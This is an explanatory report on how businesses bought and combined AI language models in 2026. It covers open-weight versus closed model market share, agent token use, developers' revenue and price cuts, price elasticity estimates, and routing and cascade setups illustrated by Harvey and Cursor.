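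However, the most popular open-weight models are not the best ones. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 belongs to the same line as V4 Flash, which Vercel identifies as DeepSeek's cheapest model. OpenRouter's top ten in early December also included an earlier version of DeepSeek's Flash model and three other models with "Flash" in their names. The highest-ranked closed model was Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place with 9.8 trillion tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, the most capable model on sale, was not in the top ten.

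Closed models are not always frontier models. Most of the growth in OpenAI's traffic on Vercel in July 2026 came from GPT-5-Nano, the cheapest model in its family. A company that switches from GPT-5-Nano to Kimi K3 increases the open-weight share and also moves to a more capable model.

Ramp, the corporate card company, measures frontier use directly. Fortune (2026) reports that frontier models' share of usage among the American businesses in Ramp's data fell from about 53% in early August 2026 to 45% by September. Both shares are much higher than OpenRouter's rankings would suggest, which may reflect Ramp's mix of customers. A fall over a single month could be temporary, but it is consistent with the marketplace records, which show weaker models gaining share in the second half of 2026.

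### How agents changed the mix

OpenRouter attributes much of the change to agents. It estimates that agents accounted for 19% of its tokens in December 2025 and 79% in November 2026, and that they overtook people in early February. It distinguishes agents from people by scoring each customer key (the code that identifies an account's requests) on seven signals, including how often its requests call other software and the time between requests. The label is based on how a key is used, so a person may be closely supervising a key that is classified as an agent.

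Agents use far more text than people do. In October 2026, the average agent request contained 86,200 tokens and the average human request about 3,500. Agent conversations averaged 112 turns, compared with 6 for human ones. Most of this text is material the agent has already read. For example, if an agent opens a 10,000-token file and rereads it in each of 100 steps, it uses a million tokens on that file.

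At that volume, small price differences add up, so companies have a strong reason to use cheaper models for an agent's routine steps. The average price for agent use on OpenRouter fell from $1.00 per million tokens in early January to $0.12 in early November, while the average for human use only halved, from $0.82 to $0.41. Discounts for stored text also lowered the agents' average, so cheaper models don't explain the whole fall.

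This seems to have become possible only once models were capable enough. OpenRouter writes that only a few developers had models good enough for long agent tasks in January and February 2026, and that open-weight models became good enough later in the year. Menlo Ventures dates the start of the boom to November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled the following week. The timing suggests that the release caused the increase, but the evidence is a before-and-after comparison, like that in the launch studies. On this account, a frontier model first made the work possible, and cheaper models took over much of it once they could do it too.

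In November, agents sent 21% of the requests on OpenRouter, used 79% of the tokens and accounted for 54% of the spending. If open-weight models do much of the rereading that agents require, their 78% share of tokens could represent a much smaller share of finished tasks.

### Why Anthropic's revenue could still grow twelvefold

In a securities filing of 2 November, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Over roughly the same period, closed models lost most of their share of tokens on OpenRouter.

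A developer's revenue from selling tokens is the market's size multiplied by the developer's share and average price. Revenue can rise while share falls if the market grows fast enough. Closed models' token volume on OpenRouter grew about fifteenfold in the year to November 2026. A company whose token sales grew at that rate could cut its average price by a fifth and still earn about twelve times as much. Anthropic's volume may have grown faster or slower.

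Anthropic earns much more per token than its rivals. In July 2026, it received 65% of spending on Vercel for 30% of the tokens, and its average price per token was 4.4 times the average for all other developers. The difference was especially clear in coding agents, where Anthropic received more than four fifths of the spending even though DeepSeek handled almost a third of the tokens.

Most of Anthropic's revenue must come from outside OpenRouter. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates that OpenRouter's own revenue was running at $140 million a year in July 2026 and growing by 29% a month. If that growth continued through September and OpenRouter kept about 5% of customers' spending, customers spent roughly $0.9 billion in the third quarter. Even all of that spending would be only about 5% of Anthropic's revenue. The rest comes from sources that OpenRouter's records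 don't cover, such as subscriptions, direct API sales and the cloud companies.

Those other customers seem to favor Anthropic more than OpenRouter's customers do. Menlo Ventures estimates that Anthropic's share of business spending on model APIs rose from 40% to 55% in a year. It also estimates that total business spending on using AI, including applications, rose from $33 billion to $177 billion. Anthropic's reported revenue at least confirms that its sales grew very quickly.

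According to Ramp's data, the top 1% of spenders account for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Anthropic's revenue can therefore grow rapidly when a small number of heavy users buy more, even while thousands of smaller companies send their work to DeepSeek.

Anthropic's growth is strong evidence that some businesses will pay a high price for capable models, but weaker evidence that they want the most capable one. In July, Claude Opus 4.8 had a larger share of spending on Vercel than Claude Fable 5, which had 13.2%, even though Fable 5 scored higher on the Intelligence Index. Fable 5 had returned to the market only on 1 July, after a three-week suspension under export controls, so its share might have risen with more time.

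The growth has also slowed. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, after rising 144% in the quarter before. On OpenRouter, weekly spending has lagged behind token use since early October, and OpenRouter suggests that customers may be managing their costs more urgently. *Edition 15* of a newsletter on the AI industry (Patience, 2026) argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers' option to use them limits what other developers can charge. That limit was not yet visible in Vercel's July figures. Anthropic's average price rose from 3.4 to 4.4 times that of other developers in one month, partly because of Fable 5's return, while open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 29% to 36%.

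## How much does price change what businesses buy?

AI models become much cheaper every year, and businesses have mostly responded by buying more AI, and often better AI, rather than spending less. In 2026, some companies reacted to large bills by limiting their use of frontier models. But total use kept growing, and spending probably slowed mainly because prices fell.

### The falling price of a given capability

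*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $8 a year from now.

Other estimates of how fast prices fall vary widely with the test and the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Epoch of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year. It also cites research finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.2-fold a year on the harder AIME 2024 exam. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model on OpenRouter about as capable as GPT-4 fell 1,000-fold in two years, or about 32-fold a year.

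Customers usually had to change models to get these savings. In 2025, the price of a closed model changed in only 1.8% of weeks, compared with 5.5% for open-weight models. When heavily used models were given more weight, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. Closed developers tended to release each new version at about the old version's price and leave the old version's price unchanged, so customers who upgraded got more capability for the same money.

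The average price on OpenRouter stayed roughly level in 2025, at close to $1 per million tokens sent and about $2 to $4 per million written, as buyers moved to better models. These averages leave out discounts for stored text, so the actual price of running agents may have fallen more than they show.

### How much cheaper open-weight models are

Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open-weight models were roughly 87% to 90% cheaper than closed models with the same Intelligence Index score. They used a regression, which estimates how price varies with one feature while holding others constant. The features included the index score, whether the model was open-weight, and how much text it could take in at once.

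The regression used the logarithm of price, so a coefficient of −2 for open-weight models means that they cost about 13.5% (e⁻²) as much as equivalent closed models, a discount of about 86.5%. The coefficient ranged from −1.91 to −2.46 depending on which other features the researchers included, so the discount ranged from about 85% to 91%.

Capability, as measured by the index score, explained only 10% of the variation in price when considered alone. A model that scored ten points higher on the 100-point scale cost about 48% more on average, while a closed model cost more than seven times as much as an open-weight one with the same score.

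Whether the discount is worth pursuing depends on the size of the bill. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that the median business on Ramp's platform spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October 2026, while the median for the top 1% of spenders was about $10,200. Suppose a company at each of these levels has 50 employees, spends its whole AI budget on closed models and could do all the same work with open-weight ones. An 87% discount would save the first company about $700 a month, and a day or two of an engineer's time could easily cost that much. The second would save more than $440,000 a month. Most companies therefore have little reason to look for a cheaper model, but the few that buy most of the tokens have a very strong reason to.

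Buyers can save even more if they also accept less capability. The venture investor Tunguz calculated that six models carried 80% of the volume on OpenRouter in the week of 10 August 2026. They scored about 77% as high as the frontier and cost an average of $0.50 per million tokens, one-fortieth of Claude Fable 5's $20.

### What the elasticity estimates measure

Economists measure how strongly buyers respond to price with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in the quantity bought when the price rises by 1%. At an elasticity of −0.5, a 10% price cut raises sales by about 5%, so the seller's revenue falls. At −2, the same cut raises sales by more than 20%, and revenue rises. Revenue stays the same when the elasticity is −1.

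Demirer and colleagues estimated this elasticity from 32,539 observations on OpenRouter, each of which records the tokens one host sold of one open-weight model on one day. In simplified form, their equation is:

log(tokens) = β × log(price) + effects of speed, delay and context length + controls

β is the elasticity, and context length is how much text the host lets the model take in at once. The researchers estimated the equation three times, adding controls to rule out other explanations for the differences in sales.

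The first version controls only for the date and gives an elasticity of −0.55. It mixes hosts of different models, and better models tend to cost more and also attract more customers. This makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are.

The second version adds a control for each model and gives an estimate of −1.08. It compares hosts that sell the same model, so differences in model quality can no longer explain why one host sells more than another, although a host can still lower quality a little by running the model with less numerical precision. This comparison works only for open-weight models, since hosts of the same closed model nearly always charge the same price.

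A host might also be cheap and popular for some lasting reason missing from the data, such as a good reputation. The third version therefore controls for each pairing of host and model. It also controls for each model on each day, which removes the effect of sudden changes in the model's popularity. The remaining variation comes from a host changing its price relative to other hosts of the same model. This version gives the researchers' preferred elasticity estimate of −1.11.

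At a price elasticity of −1.11, a host that cuts its price by 10% sells about 12% more tokens and earns about 1% more revenue. The standard error is 0.22, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to −1.54. Over that range, the same price cut could change revenue by anything from a 3% loss to a 6% gain, so the estimate is too imprecise to show whether cutting the price raises revenue.

An elasticity near −1 is low for customers choosing between hosts of the same model. If they watched prices closely and cared about little else, a 10% cut should take a large share of a rival's business. Some customers may not notice small price changes, and others may care more about speed, reliability or how a host handles their data. Such behavior would also help explain why hosts charge very different prices for the same open-weight model.

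Customers' own response to price may be even weaker than −1.11, because some don't choose the host. OpenRouter lets them name one or leave the choice to its routing software, which takes price into account. When a host cuts its price and the software sends it more requests, the increase appears in the data as a response to price, even if no customer noticed the change.

Demand can also affect price, which can bias the estimate. A host may cut its price when weak demand leaves its computers idle, or raise it when strong demand overloads them. Either would make customers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully remove this problem. Heavy demand also slows a host down, which complicates the controls for speed, but leaving those controls out gave very similar results.

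The study's most important limit is that it measures switching between hosts, which doesn't require a customer to give up any capability. A company that moves from a frontier model to a weaker one gets a different product and may need to retest its software, so the estimates don't show how many buyers would give up capability if the price gap grew.

The increase in one host's token sales after it cuts its price is a poor guide to the market as a whole. Many of those tokens come from other hosts, so total use rises by less. For this reason, Demirer and colleagues think the Jevons paradox is unlikely to apply to AI in the short run. The paradox occurs when a resource becomes cheaper to use and people use so much more of it that total spending rises. It could still apply over several years, because companies need time to find new uses for AI. The rapid growth in tokens as prices fell is consistent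 with that, but also with companies using more AI simply because it had improved.

### What a finished task costs

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low cost per completed task, because failures also cost money to correct.

Suppose model A costs $2 a try and fails 10% of the time, while model B costs $0.20 and fails 30% of the time. An employee has to repair each failure. The average cost of a task is the price of one try, plus the chance of failure multiplied by the cost of a repair.

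| Cost of repairing a failure | Model A, per task | Model B, per task |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2.10 | $0.50 |
| $9 | $2.90 | $2.90 |
| $30 | $5.00 | $9.20 |

Model A is cheaper once a repair costs more than $9, or about ten minutes of work by someone who costs the company $54 an hour. Repairs might never cost that much for a business that sorts photographs, but at a law firm they probably would on nearly every task.

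A business that can detect failures automatically, for example a programmer with a good set of tests, can retry until the model succeeds. If each try is independent, model A costs an average of $2.22 per success and model B costs $0.29. But if a person has to check every attempt, model B's extra attempts add to the cost of checking, and model A is cheaper once each check costs more than $6.10.

A general fall in prices can also favor the stronger model. If both models become 90% cheaper and wages stay the same, A costs $0.20 a try and B costs $0.02. Model A is then the cheaper choice whenever a repair costs more than $0.90. A still costs ten times as much per try, but the difference is now only $0.18, which matters much less relative to the cost of an employee's time. A business might therefore respond to falling prices by switching to a better model.

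Token prices can also be a poor guide to total cost because models use different amounts of text for the same work. Taboga compares July 2026 list prices with the cost of running each model through the whole Intelligence Index.

| Model | Price per million tokens written | Cost of the test suite |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
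| Kimi K3 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Grok 4.5 | $6.00 | $640 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $712 |

Fable 5's output tokens cost 3.3 times as much as Kimi K3's, but running the same tests on Fable 5 cost only 2.3 times as much. Kimi K3 used about 130 million output tokens on the tests, roughly twice the median for other models. Two models cost more to test than models with higher token prices. Opus 4.8 cost 9% more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM-5.2 cost 11% more than Grok 4.5.

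Fable 5 scored higher, so the gap in cost per correct answer was probably a little smaller than the gap between these totals. Kimi K3 was also less than half as fast, which might matter to a business if employees were waiting for the results.

### The reaction to large bills in 2026

Many businesses have moved to more expensive models. Star-Telegram reports that premium models' share of business AI costs rose from 5.7% in June 2025 to 55.9% in April 2026. It calls such upgrades the biggest cause of unexpected cost increases and warns that an upgrade can multiply the cost of a piece of work by 10 to 100. But premium models also handled 45.8% of tokens in April, so a premium token cost on average only about 1.5 times as much as a non-premium one. This suggests that greater use also raised bills substantially.

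By June, some customers were objecting to the price. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes one who wrote that some open-source models "are as good without the price tag". Axios thought a backlash could hurt Anthropic most because it depended so heavily on business customers, though its revenue was still growing quickly.

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that the heaviest tenth of customers provided most of the revenue and were at "very little risk" of cutting their API spending that year. Meta, for example, used 70 trillion tokens in February and was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, though SemiAnalysis estimated that it made up only 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business.

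Ramp's payment records, which cover more than 85,000 American businesses (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), offer a partial test of these views. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that spending per employee fell by about 10% in August among the top 1% of spenders, a figure Ramp later revised to 13%. This drop is weak evidence of a backlash because many engineers take vacations in August and figures from a small group of companies are volatile.

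Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, reports that the same group's spending rose 9% in October and total AI spending rose 1.65% to a new peak. SemiAnalysis was therefore broadly right about the heaviest customers, at least through October. But 1.65% is slow monthly growth for a market in which Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in one quarter earlier in the year.

Some companies limited their use of expensive models. Ramp heard from businesses that had made a cheaper model the default for all staff because they found that standard models still performed very well and cost less. A cheaper default can save money without banning expensive models.

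Few of Ramp's customers turned to Chinese or other open-weight models. In August, 6.4% of the businesses that paid for AI used open-weight models. Ramp considers that figure too high because it includes any company that pays for a routing platform, and those platforms also sell closed models. On OpenRouter, by contrast, open-weight models handled most of the tokens by November.

Interest in cheaper models was growing. *AI spend is being pulled in two different directions* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that DeepSeek appeared twice on Ramp's October list of trending software vendors, along with platforms that give businesses quick access to cheaper models. Jev, a model designed to use few tokens for particular business tasks, reached one percentage point of market adoption within a month. The list also included expensive image and video generators, so total AI spending can rise even while companies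 economize on language models.

### Price cuts by the leading developers

Closed developers, which had rarely changed their prices in 2025, made several large cuts in the second half of 2026. Ramp's effective price, which is what businesses spend on tokens divided by the number they use, fell 41%, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 in early September. It then fell another 21% in a month, according to Kharazian's November letter.

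Anthropic made one of these cuts in September without changing its main list prices. Forkast reports that the company reduced the price of rereading stored text on its Fable model by 75%, from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. Anthropic estimated that this would save about 25% on typical work and up to 45% on agents' tasks. Those estimates imply that rereading stored text had made up about a third of a typical bill and 60% of the bill for some agents. The current version, Fable 5.2, costs a further 20% less for tokens of every kind.

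The price cut led at least one large customer to move to a more capable model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, began shifting work from Claude Opus 5 to the more expensive Fable. A weaker model's main advantage is its lower price, so it can lose customers when a stronger model gets cheaper.

Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, report that Anthropic also cut prices at the cheap end of its range, introducing its small Haiku 5.5 model in October at 90% off to match OpenAI's Luna. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 lowered the cost per task for customers in the middle of the range by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

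New model pricing and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026), which cites the company's securities filing. SaaStr calculates that Anthropic added $5.4 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, down from $6.8 billion in the second. The lower prices could therefore account for roughly two fifths of the $1.4 billion difference.

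Price cuts explain little of the slowdown in quarterly revenue growth from 144% to 47%. With another $600 million, third-quarter revenue would have grown by only 52%. The effect may have been even smaller, because some customers probably used the models more once they became cheaper. At a price elasticity of −1, the extra use would have fully offset the price cuts.

The cuts came as Anthropic's costs were rising. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company returned to an operating loss. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, puts the loss at $567 million and computing and infrastructure costs at 58% of the quarter's revenue. The company attributed the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing costs and about $2 billion in charges for matching charitable donations. Yicai, the Chinese business outlet that published 吕's article, also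 reported on 27 October that OpenAI had halved the price of its new model. Anthropic would therefore have found it hard to reduce its loss by keeping its own prices high.

### Less capability, or the same for less?

Ramp's figures suggest that in 2026 businesses both paid less for strong models and used cheap models for much of their additional work. Most businesses do not appear to have given up capability.

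The best evidence that businesses moved to weaker models is the late-summer fall in frontier models' share of tokens on Ramp, from 53% to 45%. But even after the fall, the share was higher than at the start of July. The share can also fall without anyone replacing a frontier model. If a group of companies sends 53 million of its 100 million tokens to frontier models and then adds 18 million tokens of simple work on a cheaper model, the frontier share falls to 45% even though none of the original work has moved.

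Ramp found that standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet accounted for most of the growth in volume. It couldn't separate new work from work that companies had moved off frontier models, but its reports of company-wide defaults suggest the growth included both.

In October, however, frontier models' share of spending rose from 67.7% to 69.5%, Kharazian reports. If that share applies to all the AI spending Ramp tracks, which grew 1.65%, then spending on frontier models rose by about 4% and spending on other models fell by about 4%. A general shift away from frontier models would have had the opposite effect. Price cuts like Haiku's may explain part of the drop for other models. Ramp counts all of Anthropic's Opus and Fable models as frontier models, so its figures would not show a company moving from Fable to the cheaper Opus.

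Much of the new demand came from work that may not need a frontier model. Customer service and support teams accounted for 13.3% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, up from 0.8% in June. Kharazian thinks these teams are good candidates for faster, cheaper models. Engineering teams still accounted for 72%, but they had been spending less since the summer while using AI more. One would expect this if they were paying less for similar or better models.

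Even a company that falls further behind the best model on sale may not notice a loss, because its new, cheap model may still give better results than the old frontier model it replaced.

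## Do organizations use several models, and how do they divide the work?

Most large companies use several AI models, but many firms send nearly all their work to one. Firms that divide the work more evenly often give routine tasks to a cheap model and difficult ones to a more capable model. This can greatly reduce what they pay a frontier developer per task, even when that developer still receives most of their AI spending.

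### Why surveys and usage records disagree

In a16z's January 2026 survey of large companies, Wang and colleagues found that 81% were using or testing models from at least three families, up from 68% less than a year earlier. A model family is a developer's line of related models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude. But in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms used only one model in a given month. The share using more than one rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025.

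The difference in dates explains only a little of the gap. The multi-model share on Azure rose by about one percentage point a month, so another seven months at that rate would have brought it to about 57%.

Azure's records also miss any model that a firm buys elsewhere, so a bank that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude on Amazon's cloud would have counted as a single-model firm. But the records count GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini as two models, while a16z's survey would have counted them as one family.

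Company size probably matters more. a16z surveyed only very large companies, while Azure also serves much smaller firms. Suppose each team in a company has a 10% chance of choosing a model other than the company's usual one. In a company with ten teams, there is a 65% chance that at least one does so, even if no team uses more than one model.

The a16z figure also includes models that companies were only testing. In the survey, 44% of respondents used Anthropic's models in live operations, and over 63% used them either in live operations or in tests. Since 78% used OpenAI's models in live operations, at least 22% must have used both developers' models in live operations.

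Tests also raise the count of multi-model firms on Azure, because a firm that tries a second model for an afternoon counts as using two models that month. Most of these multi-model firms relied on one model for more than 90% of their use, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as a sign of experimentation. Counting single-model firms as well, at least three quarters of all firms relied this heavily on one model.

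A small share of use can still be important. If a firm sends 95% of its tokens to a cheap model and 5% to one that costs ten times as much, the expensive model accounts for about a third of its spending. In the Azure figures, this firm would look the same as one only trying out a second model.

More recent but weaker evidence suggests that companies are using more suppliers. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI models, and Harris Poll surveyed 600 chief information officers, 81% of whom expected to rely on two or more model providers in 2026. The match with a16z's 81% is a coincidence, since Dataiku asked about expected use of two providers, not current use of three model families. According to Claw Times, the monitoring company Datadog reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's share among Datadog customers had fallen from 75% to 63% in a year. Some customers may have added a second provider,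 and others may have left OpenAI altogether.

### Dividing work by department or type of task

The simplest way to use several models is to let each department choose its own. Wang and colleagues found that OpenAI led in general chatbots, company knowledge management and customer support, while Anthropic led in software development and data analysis. Google was strong in most uses except coding. A company whose programmers use Claude and whose support staff use GPT would fit this pattern, but the findings are totals across companies, so they don't show how many companies divide their work this way. OpenAI's lead may also be partly due to timing, because large companies adopted chatbots and customer support among their first uses.

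A company can also assign models by type of task. An engineer might write a rule that sends every translation to a cheap model and every contract to an expensive one. In Dataiku's survey, 93% of respondents said different models perform better for different uses. Wang and colleagues report that large companies have moved away from fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen examples) and toward sending different tasks to different models.

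Fixed rules are cheap and easy to audit, but tasks of the same type vary in difficulty. Sending every contract to a frontier model wastes money on one-page leases, while a cheap model might make a costly mistake in a merger agreement.

People who pick a model from a menu can make finer distinctions. Mowshowitz, for example, recommends using Fable 5.2 when a task is difficult, complex or long. A company whose software sends thousands of requests an hour can't have someone make that choice for each one.

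### How a router chooses a model

A router is software that makes this choice for each request. By July 2026, large AI bills had led companies to look for such tools, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A typical router works like this:

1. A request arrives, and the router analyzes features such as its length and subject.
2. The router estimates each model's chance of giving an acceptable answer, using records of how the models handled similar requests.
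3. It sends the request to the cheapest model whose chance is above a threshold that the company has set.
4. The user gets the answer, and any sign of its quality, such as a complaint or a failed test, helps to improve later estimates.

Suppose the threshold is 90%. The router might estimate that a cheap model has a 97% chance of handling a question about a lost password, but only a 60% chance of resolving a disputed refund. It would send the password question to the cheap model and the refund dispute to a stronger one. RouteLLM, an early research system from 2024, learned to make such predictions from people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers.

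The router makes its estimate before any model starts work, and a request may give little sign of how hard it is. "Is this clause enforceable?" is four words, but the answer may depend on a 200-page agreement and the law of two countries. If the router wrongly chooses the cheap model, the user may get a plausible answer and never learn that the stronger model would have given a better one. The estimates also go out of date when developers release new models or the company's work changes.

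Agents are harder to route because the discount for stored text applies only to the model that has already processed it. If the router moves an agent to another model partway through a task, the new model has to process all the accumulated text at the full price, which is nearly eight times the stored price on average, according to OpenRouter. Suppose an agent running on Fable 5.2 has accumulated 100,000 tokens. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for stored text on that model, so rereading the accumulated text for the next step costs 2 cents. A cheaper model that charges $1 per million tokens for new text would cost 10 cents to read it for the first time. The move would save money only if the agent did enough work on the cheaper model to make up the extra 8 cents.

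Developers may take over some of this routing. Fortune reports that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in September 2026 that she would like business customers to pay only for completed work. OpenAI would then have a reason to use the cheapest model that could finish each job, and customers might not know which one it used.

### How a cascade works

In a cascade, a cheap model tries each task first, and a stronger model takes over only if the result fails a check. The check might be an automatic test, a score from another model, the cheap model's own assessment or a person's review. FrugalGPT, a research system from 2023, used a small trained model to score each answer and accepted those that scored high enough.

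Suppose the cheap model costs $0.20 a task, the frontier model costs $2, and 25% of tasks escalate, meaning that they go on to the frontier model. Every task incurs the first cost and a quarter of them incur the second, so the average is:

$0.20 + 0.25 × $2 = $0.70

The company now spends an average of $0.70 a task, 65% less than the $2 it would spend by sending every task to the frontier model. The frontier model still accounts for $0.50 of that $0.70, or 71%. But its developer used to earn $2 a task, so the company would have to run four times as many tasks to spend as much on the frontier model as before.

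At these prices, and ignoring errors, the cascade saves money until 90% of tasks escalate. The cost of errors can cancel that saving at a much lower escalation rate. Suppose the cheap model gets 30 of 100 tasks wrong. The check catches 20 of those errors and wrongly rejects 5 good answers, so 25 tasks escalate and 10 errors go undetected. If the frontier model fails on 4 of the escalated tasks, the cascade makes 14 errors in total. If the frontier model would have made 10 errors on all 100 tasks, the company saves $130 but gets four extra errors, so it loses money if each extra error costs more than $32.50.

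A stricter check catches more errors but sends more work to the expensive model. Cascades are also slower on hard tasks, because the user waits for both models and the check. They work better for drafts than for actions, because a stronger model can't simply start again if the weaker one has already emailed a customer or deleted a file.

### Harvey's legal assistant

Harvey, which makes AI software for law firms, uses a cascade in which the cheap model itself can hand off a task. Harvey gives everyday tasks to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, along with a tool for judging whether a task is too hard. If it is, GLM-5.2 passes the task to Anthropic's Fable 5, according to 凤凰网's *硅谷开始在大模型上“消费降级”了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report from 24 July 2026.

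Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and trains open-weight models, tested a similar arrangement with Harvey on 100 legal tasks. A task counted as passed only if the finished document met every criterion experts had written for it. An earlier model, GLM 5.1, did most of the work and could consult Claude Opus 4.7 when uncertain. It did so an average of 0.83 times per task, usually while checking its work. The table includes several models working alone for comparison.

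| Arrangement | Tasks passed out of 100 | Total cost | Cost per passed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 with advice from Opus 4.7 | 18 | $368 | $20.44 |
| Kimi K2.6 after further training | 15 | $84 | $5.60 |
| Opus 4.7 | 14 | $954 | $68.14 |
| GLM 5.1 | 12 | $121 | $10.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | $560 | $50.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 11 | $75 | $6.82 |

Fireworks AI emphasizes that GLM with advice from Opus beat Opus alone at 39% of the cost. The saving is large, but a lead of four tasks in 100 could easily be due to chance, and the advice tripled the cost of using GLM. Kimi K2.6 with further training passed only three fewer tasks than GLM with advice, for less than a quarter of the price, so a cheap specialized model may be better value than a cheap model with an expensive adviser. However, Fireworks trained Kimi on successful attempts at tasks from the same benchmark, so the training may help less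 with a law firm's real work. Kimi's $84 cost also excludes the training.

Every arrangement passed fewer than a fifth of the tasks. A lawyer would have to find and correct the faults in the rest, which would probably cost far more than using any of the models.

Harvey has since built its own specialized model, Tenet, by further training Kimi K3 for long legal tasks. Fireworks AI, its partner in the project, reports that Tenet completes nearly twice as many tasks as the original Kimi K3 and costs $5.92 a task, compared with $5.62. If the improvement carries over to clients' work, Harvey may need frontier models less often.

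### Cursor's planners and workers

A company can also divide a single large job between models. The coding company Cursor tested this with what it calls a swarm, a large team of agents working together, and published the results on 20 July 2026, according to *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026). The swarm had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual without access to the original code. Building a web browser was an earlier Cursor project, though 凤凰网 describes it as the task in this test.

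Cursor had planner agents split the job into small tasks and worker agents carry them out. In some runs it used one model for both roles, and in others it used a frontier model to plan and its own cheap model, Composer 2.5, to write the code. Cursor found that every mix produced work of similar quality. The costs come from The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

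| Planner | Workers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Composer 2.5 | $1,339 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | $1,928 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Composer 2.5 | $2,234 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | $5,153 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | $10,565 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5 | $20,057 |

Press reports compare the $10,565 run with the $1,339 run, which cost 87% less, but those runs had different planners as well as different workers. When the planner stayed the same, Composer workers reduced the cost by 74% with Opus as the planner and by 89% with Fable.

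Judging by The Decoder's figures, the $10,565 GPT-5.5 run cost more than the $1,339 run with Opus and Composer mainly because it used 5.7 times as many tokens (14.7 billion versus 2.6 billion). Its average cost per token was only about 1.4 times as high. The Decoder nevertheless attributes the gap in worker costs between the two runs almost entirely to token prices.

Grok 4.5 did the whole job for $1,928, so a company could have saved most of the money by choosing one cheaper model. None of the six runs used Composer as the planner, so it is hard to tell how much the frontier planners contributed.

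The SQLite task is also unusually well suited to being divided among models. SQLite's 835-page manual describes the finished program in great detail, and Cursor could check the result against millions of database queries with known answers. Cursor found that the main constraint was describing the intended result accurately, and few businesses have such a detailed description of what they want. Many business agents also do much shorter jobs, which leave little to divide. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68% of agents in live use completed no more than ten steps before a person intervened.

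### How far to trust the advertised savings

Companies that sell routing tools have an interest in reporting large savings. Ramp, which now offers a router, advertises an average saving of 40% and quotes a customer that cut its model costs by 92%. A chart on the same page is labeled "40% lower", but its data show costs falling from 100 to 70, a saving of 30%. The router is free through 2026, so customers' savings could shrink if Ramp later charges for it.

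How much a cascade saves depends on what the company did before. In the earlier example, the cascade cost $0.70 a task, 65% less than using the frontier model for everything. If the company had already been sending 60% of its tasks to the cheap model under a fixed rule, its average cost would have been $0.92 a task, and the cascade would have saved only 24%. Many of the businesses that made a cheaper model their default in 2026 are probably closer to this second case.

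Saving money on each request may not reduce the total bill. State of AI's *Tokens Got 75% Cheaper. Companies Blew Their AI Budgets Anyway* (2026) points out that a cheaper model lowers the price of each request but does not limit the number of requests. On OpenRouter, the average price per token fell 84% between early January and late November 2026. Over the same period, customers' paid use grew 52-fold and their spending 8.4-fold.

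### Fewer tasks for frontier models

Businesses that use several models seem so far to be using frontier models for fewer kinds of task, but they are still willing to pay for them. OODA Loop's *Corporate America Has Suddenly Decided to Stop Blowing Money on AI* reports a Wall Street Journal finding that many companies were adding cheaper models alongside products from OpenAI and Anthropic. Zoom, for example, uses models from both developers and several open-weight models. The chief executive of Hex, which makes data analysis software, said that about half of its customers had added Kimi to their work within two weeks, though some may only have been trying it.

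Companies are using more model suppliers, but their spending has become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together received 86% of business spending on model APIs in 2026, up from 67% a year earlier, while Google's share fell from 21% to 9%. Those figures include the developers' cheaper models, and Menlo has a stake in Anthropic. Still, they are consistent with what Ramp's economist, Kharazian, told Fortune, that businesses are willing to pay high prices but mid-priced models "are also really good".

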